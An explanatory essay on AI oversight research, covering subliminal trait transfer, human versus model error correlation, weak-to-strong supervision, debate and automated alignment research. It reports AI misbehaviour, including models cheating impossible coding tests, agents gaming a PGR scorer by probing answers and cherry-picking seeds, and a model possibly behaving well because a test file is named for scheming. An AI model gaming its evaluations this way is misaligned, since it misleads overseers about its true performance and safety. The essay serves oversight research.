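A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's trait even from data in which no reader would find it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a student on the sequences alone. They reported that the student also came to prefer owls.

A teacher can also pass on traits more serious than a favourite animal. When the teacher was *misaligned*, meaning it behaved in ways its developers did not intend, its students produced harmful outputs too. Nature Asia reports that this happened even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

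In their original post, Cloud and colleagues said that the effect occurs only when teacher and student were fine-tuned from the same pretrained base model. In the published version, they say it occurs mainly between copies of the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. New experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed some transfer between small networks that started from different parameters, according to *Subliminal Learning*, a summary by the teaching site DAIR.AI.

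How the traits pass from teacher to student is unclear, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the traits they tested were simple, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that restricts how a model's parameters can change. Researchers had found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open models, one Qwen and one Gemma. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check the LoRA explanation on the GPT models.

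Preference leakage passes on a teacher's writing habits, even between unrelated models. Subliminal learning passes on traits through data that has no evident connection to them, and it seems to need a close relationship between the models.

This kind of trait transfer is unlikely to explain much of what happens in a typical weak-to-strong experiment, because the small and large models come from separate pretraining runs. It is a greater concern when a developer has one copy of a model write training data for another. The known cases involve sequences and other generated text. A yes-or-no verdict carries much less information, so these cases do not establish how much of a trait could pass through verdicts alone.

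A student model trained on a human reviewer's labels can learn the reviewer's mistakes. In experiments where the overseer and student share a base model, the student may also learn errors through that shared base, which would not happen with human labels.

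## Whether humans make the same mistakes as models

People learn from more than text. They handle objects, use instruments and live with the results of being wrong, so they may know that a claim is false even when thousands of web pages repeat it. But people wrote most of the text that models learn from, and developers then tune models towards answers that people approve of. Many of a model's errors could therefore come from people, and a human overseer would miss them too.

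Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that doctors and language models make mistakes for different reasons. Tired and burnt-out doctors report more major errors, and doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Models invent references, and their accuracy can change when the same clinical facts appear in a different order. But a model trained on medical writing may also learn the habits of thought that mislead doctors.

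Doctors and models can both "anchor", which means settling too early on one explanation. They may still misdiagnose different patients, since a doctor may anchor on a first impression and a model on whatever comes first in the prompt. To find out, researchers have to give both the same cases. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors resembled each other more than they resembled doctors' errors. They also cite a study of breast X-rays in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. These findings are compatible, because people can share many errors with a model and still share fewer than another model would.

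### People and models judging the same items

Shi and colleagues made this comparison on tasks that resemble AI oversight. In October 2026 they reported 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. For some items, raters judged whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Other items tested reasoning, cultural knowledge and the ability to look up facts.

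The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each item, the human answer was the most common answer among three raters, and the model's answer was its most common one in five attempts. People working without AI help were right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The bottom-right figure in this table can be calculated from the others.

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
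|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. People were also wrong on 63% of the items Sonnet got wrong.

Error correlations of 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini suggest that a second model would have corrected fewer of Sonnet's errors than people would. On the 3,163 test items used to calculate these correlations, people and Gemini were almost equally accurate, at 64.6% and 64.9%. But people were right on about 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while Gemini was right on only 24%.

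Some of this difference seems to reflect caution rather than knowledge. When a household task named its objects and actions explicitly, people refused more readily than Sonnet. They correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, but also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. Sonnet correctly refused only two unsafe tasks that people accepted, and wrongly refused one safe task that they accepted. In reports about insider trading, Sonnet flagged deception more readily than people did. It caught four deceptive messages that people missed, but wrongly flagged 31 honest messages that people cleared. A developer might close part of both gaps by adjusting how readily the model answers "unsafe" or "deceptive", without any human overseer.

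The items are also harder than typical oversight work. Shi and colleagues left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, because an almost perfect judge leaves people little to correct. The 12.7% therefore applies to tasks chosen for their difficulty, and people would correct a much smaller share of all answers on easier tasks.

### Fake photographs and visual puzzles

The gap between human–model and model–model figures is wider for images. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without forensic training to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The photographs were of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged parcels and spoiled food. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, judged the full set of 200 real and 1,200 generated images. The models tended to judge the same images correctly,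 with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. The correlations between people and each model were only 0.26 to 0.34.

Participants' explanations suggest that everyday experience helped them spot generated images. One generated photograph showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models confidently classified it as real, and their explanations mentioned natural lighting and texture. Experience did not stop people from rejecting 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal in printed receipts.

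The models' errors were highly correlated because all four leaned towards "real", never calling a real photograph fake, and because some image generators produced better fakes than others. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, while Tan and colleagues calculated that independent models would all have missed 9.9%. Their calculation uses a single average detection rate. Using each model's rate for each generator instead raises the figure expected from independent models to about 29%, so most of the excess comes from differences in quality between the generators.

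*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's and models' success rates was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models. But three of the four models were GPT-OSS-120B at different levels of reasoning effort, so the higher range partly reflects comparisons of one model with itself.

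People and models failed on different puzzles but made similar kinds of mistakes. In one puzzle, the solver had to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. People's most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. LeGris and colleagues used a language model to find short programs that reproduced each wrong answer. For both people and models, these programs tended to be simpler than the correct rule, and the most common fault was relying on the wrong feature, such as position. Classifiers given only the operations in these programs could not reliably distinguish human errors from those of the two most accurate model configurations.

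The search covered only programs a few edits away from the correct one and reproduced roughly half of the wrong answers. It was likely to miss stranger errors, where people and models might differ most.

### How much of the difference is noise

Because people are inconsistent, some of the gap between the human and model figures may be noise. In the photograph study, people made 2,574 definite judgments on roughly 1,000 images, or about 2.6 per image. The table starts from an observed correlation of 0.30 between people and models and shows what it would be without noise, under three assumptions about how well people agree with each other.

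| Correlation between two people's results on the same image | Reliability of the average of 2.6 judgments | Human–model correlation without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.35 |

If agreement is very low, the corrected figure nearly reaches the bottom of the models' range. Agreement could plausibly be that low, because people detected only 49% to 62% of the fakes from the four best generators and must often have been guessing. The photograph study is therefore weak evidence about how much human errors differ from models' errors, despite the large gap it found.

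The comparison by Shi and colleagues is more robust, because three people rated every item and noise could explain the whole gap only if their combined reliability were as low as about 0.47. The effect of voting gives some idea of how noisy individual raters were. On the cultural questions, individuals were right 60% of the time and the three-person vote 71%, so voting removed many slips. On the deception and household-robot tasks, voting added less than two percentage points. The raters may have agreed with each other, or many may have been guessing, since voting doesn't help people who are guessing between two options.

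Noise also inflates the number of apparent human corrections. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of a model's errors, but it would be useless for correcting the model because it would also be wrong on half of the model's right answers. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, and some of those human answers must have been lucky guesses.

Attempts to use the corrections had little success. Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between the human and the model answer, mostly by comparing how confident each was. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below using only the human or only the model, whichever was more accurate. This would be expected if many corrections were lucky, since no rule can predict luck, but poor confidence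 measures would have the same effect. Having a second panel of raters answer the same items would help to separate the two explanations. If both panels corrected the same errors, people probably noticed something that the model did not.

### Forecasts

Forecasting produced the closest match between human and model errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models on two collections of questions. The error correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, which draws its questions from prediction markets and time series, and 0.216 on predicting the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

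The first figure is too high to take at face value. As with the forecasts that Spiro studied, the shared outcome inflates the correlation. The errors are also oddly large. The average squared error was 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, but answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Telling the model to be contrarian cut its error to 0.22, which would be surprising if its original forecasts had been sensible. The survey experiments are a better guide, and they suggest that the errors overlap only modestly.

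Changing the prompt rarely removed the overlap. Byun and Wilder tried several instructions, such as asking the model to predict and correct human errors or to consider factors that others might have missed. The correlation became negative in only one of twelve tests, which used the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments. That prompt lowered the correlation to −0.338 but also made the model's predictions less accurate.

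The two researchers also worked out how much overlap a person can tolerate when they don't know how accurate the model is. In their basic mathematical model, the person is guaranteed to benefit from the model's forecasts only if

shared error < model's link to the truth × share of noise in the person's own estimates

Shared error is the largest covariance the person considers possible between their own errors and the model's. The link to the truth is the smallest covariance they consider possible between the forecast and the outcome. If the link is at least 0.5 and noise makes up 20% of the variation in the person's estimates, the shared error must be below 0.1 for them to rely on the model safely. If noise makes up only 10%, the limit falls to 0.05. More accurate people therefore need a model whose errors are more independent of their own.

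### Misconceptions that models learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, was an early and influential test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. It has 817 questions, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, because they were better at predicting text and therefore better at reproducing what people often write, including the mistakes.

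The test left out many questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly, so it overstated how often models repeated falsehoods in ordinary use. It did show that models can pick up human misconceptions from text. People scored 94%, which matters just as much for oversight, because a model can share an error with the people who wrote its training text but not with the person checking its answer.

Human feedback could correct many of these falsehoods, because a rater who knows that knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis can reject the claim that it does. But it would reinforce a misconception that most raters hold.

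TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions have been public for five years, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. In 2024, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja also showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time without using the question. Evans and colleagues released a version with two options per question in 2025 to fix this.

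### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

In the game of Go, people could see a mistake that much stronger Go programs missed. KataGo plays Go better than any person, and it learned by playing against itself, so it did not copy its mistakes from human writing. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although it was not good at Go in general. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until the ring was lost.

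A strong amateur on the research team learned the method and used it to beat KataGo consistently without help from a computer. Other leading programs, trained by different teams, had the same weakness, which people did not share. If one of these programs had been asked to assess another's position, it could easily have missed the danger.

However, a program found the weakness by searching for ways to beat KataGo. People had not found it by watching KataGo play, though they understood it afterwards. Go's rules also settle who won, so nobody could argue that KataGo had a deeper plan. If a superhuman system gave strange advice about medicine or economics, an overseer might not be able to tell a blunder from an insight.

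The weakness was hard to remove even after researchers understood it. A follow-up study in 2024 tested three defences, including training on similar positions and changing the program's architecture. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of the same attack.

### When people see the model's answer first

In most of these comparisons, people judged without seeing the model's output. Real overseers usually see it, and many scalable oversight proposals also give them help from a model. Both the output and the help can make overseers' errors more like the model's.

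Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the helping model was wrong, without help | The same items, with help |
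|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's list of answers | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With a model's help, people's overall accuracy stayed close to the 62.5% they achieved alone, but they did better where the model was right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, and much worse where it was wrong. These figures imply that Sonnet's help raised the error correlation between people and Sonnet from about 0.39 to 0.62, roughly the level between Sonnet and Gemini, which made people about as poor a check on Sonnet as another model.

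Offering alternatives did not prevent this. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but the list included a correct one, raters seldom picked the correct one. On the deception items, they did so in 11% of the cases where they chose a listed answer. In one example, an agent bought shares after an insider tip and mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. All three unassisted raters judged the report honest, which matched the answer key. The three assisted raters, who were given Sonnet's reasons for both verdicts, all called the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

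The raters with and without help took part in separate studies, and there is no record that the researchers assigned them at random, so differences between the groups could explain some of the change. But the drop was almost the same with both kinds of help, and randomized trials support the same conclusion. Amoei and colleagues cite one in which wrong recommendations from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

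Models can also conform to people. In another medical trial, when a model answered after the doctor, it repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 58 cases. When it answered first, it gave all the diagnoses that the doctor later listed in only 3% of cases. If a clinic wants two independent opinions, the doctor and the model should each record one before seeing the other's.

#### Confirmation bias

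People tend to favour information that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. An overseer who believes that a model is usually right may therefore look for reasons to accept its answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who knew that the model was correct most of the time but not always. Each person answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, once alone and again after a conversation with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right.

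People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the conversation. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

People still reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the correct answer when they asked it again. In 40 others, they drew out contradictions in its answers or pieced together the correct one by questioning it in different ways. Questioning a model can therefore help someone who lacks the relevant knowledge, but it worked on only about a fifth of the 192 questions.

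Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because the extra doubt also lowered their accuracy when the model was right, which was three times out of four. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

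Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the first sandwiching trial, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people and a model together did better than either alone. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that talking to the model made people less accurate. Participants may have done well mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If they succeeded because they had knowledge the model lacked, their advantage will shrink as models' knowledge grows.

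### Research written by models and reviewed by people

Developers hope that AI agents will do much of the research on whether future AI systems are safe, with people reviewing the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in this work will be harder for reviewers to catch than errors in human research, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The argument concerns questions with no clear test of success, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. People often misjudge such questions. In most sciences later results expose the mistake, but a lab that wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

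Evidence from papers written by AI agents may be less independent than it looks. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one agent also share their training data and parameters. Agents can also write far more papers than people can, so reviewers would have less time to find what the papers have in common.

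Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that is testing whether a model schemes against its developers and names the test file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well. An error like this is easy to fix once someone notices it. People also understood KataGo's mistake with the ring of stones easily, but had not thought to look for it. Still more capable systems may make some arguments that rest on concepts people cannot follow at all, and then pointing to the error would not be enough.

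The evidence so far comes mostly from errors that people caught. For example, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to find, but they are predicting what will happen on harder tasks.

They also expect training to make the remaining errors harder to detect. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training on the reviewers' approval penalizes only those 80. If it removes 70 of them, the reports contain 30 errors, and reviewers catch a third of them. The work is better, but it still contains 20 errors that reviewers miss. That number would rise if the agent also learned to make new kinds of errors that reviewers approve of.

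The same process could reduce the share of errors that people correct in other kinds of oversight. The raters were right on 37% of Sonnet's errors, but Sonnet had not been trained to win their approval on those items. If a developer trained a model on those raters' verdicts, the training would first remove the errors they could recognize.

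## What experiments with model overseers can show about human oversight

An experiment in which a small model oversees a large one is direct evidence only about small models. To draw a conclusion about people from it, researchers need four more premises besides the result itself:

1. The oversight method works when a weak model oversees a strong one.
2. The weak model falls about as far short of the strong model as people would fall short of a superhuman system.
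3. The weak model shares about as many errors with the strong model as people would share with the superhuman system.
4. The strong model can imitate the weak model's errors about as easily as the superhuman system could imitate human errors.
5. The strong model's knowledge is about as hard to draw out as the superhuman system's would be.

If all five are true, the method should work for people too, but the experiment supports only the first. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has weaker language models judge stronger ones, and cites Burns and colleagues as evidence that this arrangement can work in principle. The results from Burns and colleagues show that a weak model can supervise a strong one, but not that the weak model resembles a person.

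The argument can still hold if one of the other premises is false. If the weak model had a harder job than people would have, a method that worked with the model should also work with people, but a method that failed might still work with them. If the model had an easier job, a failure would be evidence that the method would fail with people too, but a success would not be evidence that it would work with them. So researchers need to know whether each difference between models and people makes the model's job harder or easier.

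### Why researchers use models in place of people

*Artificial sandwiching* replaces the non-expert in a sandwiching experiment with a deliberately weakened model. Its main attraction is speed. A study with people can need weeks of setup, and each question may take a participant tens of minutes, while a test with two models can finish in hours. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared several oversight methods on nine tasks with about five million model calls, far more than researchers could ask of human judges.

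Two versions of the same assistant have no obvious conflict. If the strong model is helpful and better informed, the weak model does best by accepting every answer it gets, which is not oversight. Researchers therefore usually create a conflict by telling a model to argue for a wrong answer.

Using a weak model in place of a human overseer works for debates about questions with two possible answers, but human overseers also have preferences that the strong model has to learn. In most of these experiments, the weak model only has to answer a question correctly. A closer imitation would give the weak model a hidden goal and test whether the strong model ends up serving it.

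### How large the gap is, and what kind

Burns and colleagues found that a wider capability gap between supervisor and student can help or hurt, depending on the task. On language tasks, the largest students recovered the largest share of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Of the two, only the language results give reason for hope when extrapolated to superhuman systems.

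When the overseer was much smaller than the model it trained, using models of intermediate size between them helped in chess. The smallest model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for an even larger one. The method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

Two overseers can also be equally accurate but reliable on different questions. Burns and colleagues warn that chess puzzles that are easy for people may be hard for models, and vice versa. When they had GPT-4 estimate the difficulty of questions, its estimates matched other measures fairly well in mathematics but less well on some language tasks, where it tended to rate long questions as harder. Those questions may be easier for small models, because a long question often supplies more context.

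The choice of questions matters because students don't always generalize from easy examples to hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. A person and a small model that were each right 70% of the time could therefore teach a student quite different things if they were right on different questions.

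Other experiments create the gap by hiding information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judge was not allowed to read. This tests how well a judge weighs evidence, but it can reveal little about shared misconceptions, because a judge has no mistaken beliefs about the plot of a story it has never seen.

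Kenton and colleagues compared gaps in information with gaps in ability. When they hid an article from the judge, it usually did better with debate than when answering alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better on its own. A superhuman system would have more ability than its human overseers as well as more information, so the less encouraging result is more relevant to overseeing one.

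### Knowledge that people have already written down

*Pretraining leakage* occurs when the strong model has already seen human-level answers to the test task. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained questions similar to the science questions in their experiments. A large model may have read both the pet-care pages that call pale laurel safe and a toxicology handbook that lists it as poisonous. Even poor labels may then be enough to bring out the handbook's answer. A superhuman system's most valuable knowledge would not be in any handbook and may be harder to bring out, so the experimental results could be too optimistic.

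The training method can also introduce leakage. Burns and colleagues raised PGR on chatbot preferences by roughly 10–20 points by first training the strong model on the chatbot responses, without the human preferences. They acknowledge that people or stronger models may have written some of those responses, so the strong model may have seen better work than its supervisor could have produced.

To answer this objection in part, they ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels, so they had not seen the right answers in pretraining. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set with a thousand categories. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each student's internal features to match those labels, then tested it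 on 10,000 more photographs.

| Student | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor, so weak labels can elicit knowledge that a model did not learn from labelled examples. This is good evidence that leakage does not explain all weak-to-strong generalization. However, this result can't be used to estimate how much leakage inflated the results on language tasks, because the image task differs from those tasks in many other ways.

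The image experiment also does not reproduce the superhuman case, because people chose the categories and can recognize most of what is in the photographs. As in chess, the stronger student recovered less of its performance gap than the weaker one. The students had no practice at predicting AlexNet, so the experiment does not address the problem of imitation.

### How well a model can predict its overseer

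The other main reason Burns and colleagues give for caution is *imitation saliency*, or how easily a student can represent its supervisor's errors. A future system would not see a human reviewer's verdict in its prompt, as the students saw their supervisor's in the extreme test. But pretraining on human writing would have given it practice at predicting what people will say, while the students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models.

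Training would favour imitating the reviewer over giving the right answer wherever the reviewer was wrong. But it is not obvious that a more capable system would learn to imitate, because it should also be better at working out the right answer.

This difference between models and people may be shrinking. If one of the GPT-5 models that wrote training text for GPT-6 Astra supervised Astra in an experiment, Astra might already have learned that model's habits from the text. Such an experiment would resemble human oversight more closely than the original experiments did, and its PGR would probably be lower, all else equal.

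### The same overseer as judge and as teacher

If people share fewer errors with a model than another model does, experiments with model overseers underestimate how well people can judge that model's answers, but they may not underestimate how well people can train it. Suppose a strong model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong after training on correct answers. A small model and a person each get 30 wrong, but the person shares fewer errors with the strong model, and the strong model can predict the person's errors more easily. Assume also that the strong model keeps every right answer its supervisor gives, whether the supervisor is the small model or the person.

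| | Small model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shared with the strong model | 8 | 5 |
| **As judge:** strong model's errors it can catch | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| **As teacher:** errors the student could correct | 22 | 25 |
| Of those, errors the student copies | 5 | 20 |
| Student's accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| PGR | 85% | 25% |

A person judges better than the small model but teaches worse, so a judging experiment with the small model would underestimate human oversight, and a training experiment would greatly overestimate it. In judging, the harm comes from errors the overseer shares with the model it judges. In training, a student can correct errors it doesn't share with its supervisor, but only if it doesn't learn to predict them.

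The next table applies the same distinction to the main differences between model and human overseers.

| Difference | Mechanism | Likely bias of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People share fewer errors with the overseen model | A model judge misses errors that people would catch | Too gloomy about judging |
| People hold false beliefs that the model judge lacks | The model judge catches errors that people would approve | Too hopeful about judging |
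| Future systems can predict human errors (imitation saliency) | They copy errors that today's students correct | Too hopeful about training |
| The strong model has read human-level answers (pretraining leakage) | Weak labels easily draw out what it knows | Too hopeful about training |
| People tire and make slips | Slips let errors past a judge, but a student can average out random errors in labels | Too hopeful about judging, too gloomy about training |
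| Developers have trained today's debaters to be honest | They argue poorly for false answers | Too hopeful about judging |
| Models have had little training in judging debates | They misjudge arguments that people could weigh | Too gloomy about judging |

The last row comes from Kenton and colleagues, who suspect that developers tune models to answer questions directly because most benchmarks test that. The fifth row relies on the finding that student models trained on randomly flipped labels can become far more accurate than the labels.

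The first row has the best direct support. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, people were right on 37% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, while Gemini was right on 24%. That advantage could shrink if people saw a model's suggestions first, or if the overseen model had been trained on their approval.

### People and models judging the same debates

Studies of debate come closest to directly testing whether model overseers can stand in for human ones. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most of these studies, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

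*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used only human judges and varied whether people or AI systems did the arguing. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. When AI systems argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, which was not a significant difference. This was partly because the AI consultants were much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. A study can therefore make consultancy look safe only because its consultants are bad at defending wrong answers.

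Khan and colleagues had both people and models judge debates in which two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers to questions about stories hidden from the judges. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

| Judge's accuracy | People | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

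The three conditions ranked in the same order for model judges as for people, and debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both. Consultancy, however, helped people by 18 points and models by only 6. A lab that had tested both methods only on models would have measured debate's advantage over consultancy as 22 points instead of 10, and might have concluded that consultancy barely helps.

A judge that always believed the consultant would be right half the time, so the model judges' 54% accuracy was barely better than blind trust. One possible reason is self-preference, since GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the model judges, also wrote the arguments. Preferring its own writing would make little difference in a debate, where the same model writes both sides, but it could make the judge trust a lone consultant too much.

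The human judges had advantages too. They practised for five weeks, and the researchers kept only the 21 of 30 recruits who agreed with other judges and explained their decisions well, so ordinary reviewers might have done worse. The most common cause of human mistakes in debates was that the debater with the right answer argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations, so better debaters might raise human accuracy further.

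Kenton and colleagues confirmed that debate beat consultancy on a wider range of tasks, but they used only model judges, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Khan's comparison suggests that debate may also beat consultancy with human judges, but that the size of its advantage may differ.

In a more realistic version of consultancy, the consultant argued for whichever answer it believed. On tasks without a hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge that accepted every recommendation would score 84% while catching no errors. The model judges came close to this, because the consultant convinced them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the equivalent debates, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

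Some of the judges' behaviour may have no human counterpart. Judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than expected from its general ability, and Kenton and colleagues speculate that the judges favoured models from their own family.

Newer comparisons also find that models can reproduce some features of human judgment but not others. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) had people and models rate the same debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B agreed with the raters slightly more closely than that. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. If those models replaced people in an experiment, they might rank the speeches correctly but misjudge how many would pass a fixed standard.

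#### Errors that people share with each other

Model judges are least useful for studying false beliefs that are common among people and rare among models. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they hoped that each debater's best strategy would be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Later mathematical work proves guarantees against dishonest debaters. However, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that this work treats human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. If most people wrongly believe that pale laurel is safe for dogs, a debate could meet the conditions of such a proof and still end with the wrong answer.

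Experiments with people are therefore needed to show whether debate corrects systematic human error. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. A consultant who agreed with a participant's existing belief often strengthened it, whether or not it was true, while participants often resisted a consultant who disagreed.

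Debate helped people judge the claims, but they still misjudged about three in ten. A model judge would predict the remaining errors poorly unless it held the same beliefs as those people and was equally resistant to changing them. Researchers can instruct a model to play a person with a given belief, but they would still need human results to check whether it judges claims as such people do.

### When researchers optimize the stand-in

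Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong research is the most ambitious recent use of a weak model in place of human supervisors. Its AI agents reached a PGR of 97% using a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and a four-billion-parameter one as the student. The project cost about $18,000 and took 800 agent-hours.

The agents had a scoring service that human overseers would lack, because nobody could run one for a superhuman system whose answers people cannot check. After each attempt, the service compared the student's predictions with the correct answers and reported the PGR. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test questions in effect became tuning questions, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

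Some agents exploited the scoring by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to discover the correct answer. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which bypassed both the supervisor and the student. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries, but the agents' repeated attempts show how easily a high PGR can come from something other than better supervision.

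The successful methods also depend on how the supervisor's errors relate to the strong model's. One method, with a PGR of 93%, searches the strong model's internal activations for a signal that seems to track truth. It then gives more weight to training examples where that signal agrees with the supervisor's label. Agreement is good evidence that a label is correct when the supervisor and the strong model make unrelated errors. If both have learned the same falsehood, the method will give more weight to the false label.

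This method could work better or worse with human supervisors. People might share fewer errors with the strong model, which would make agreement more trustworthy. But the signal might track what people generally believe, in which case agreement would be strongest on popular misconceptions. The experiment used two Qwen models, so it cannot show which would happen.

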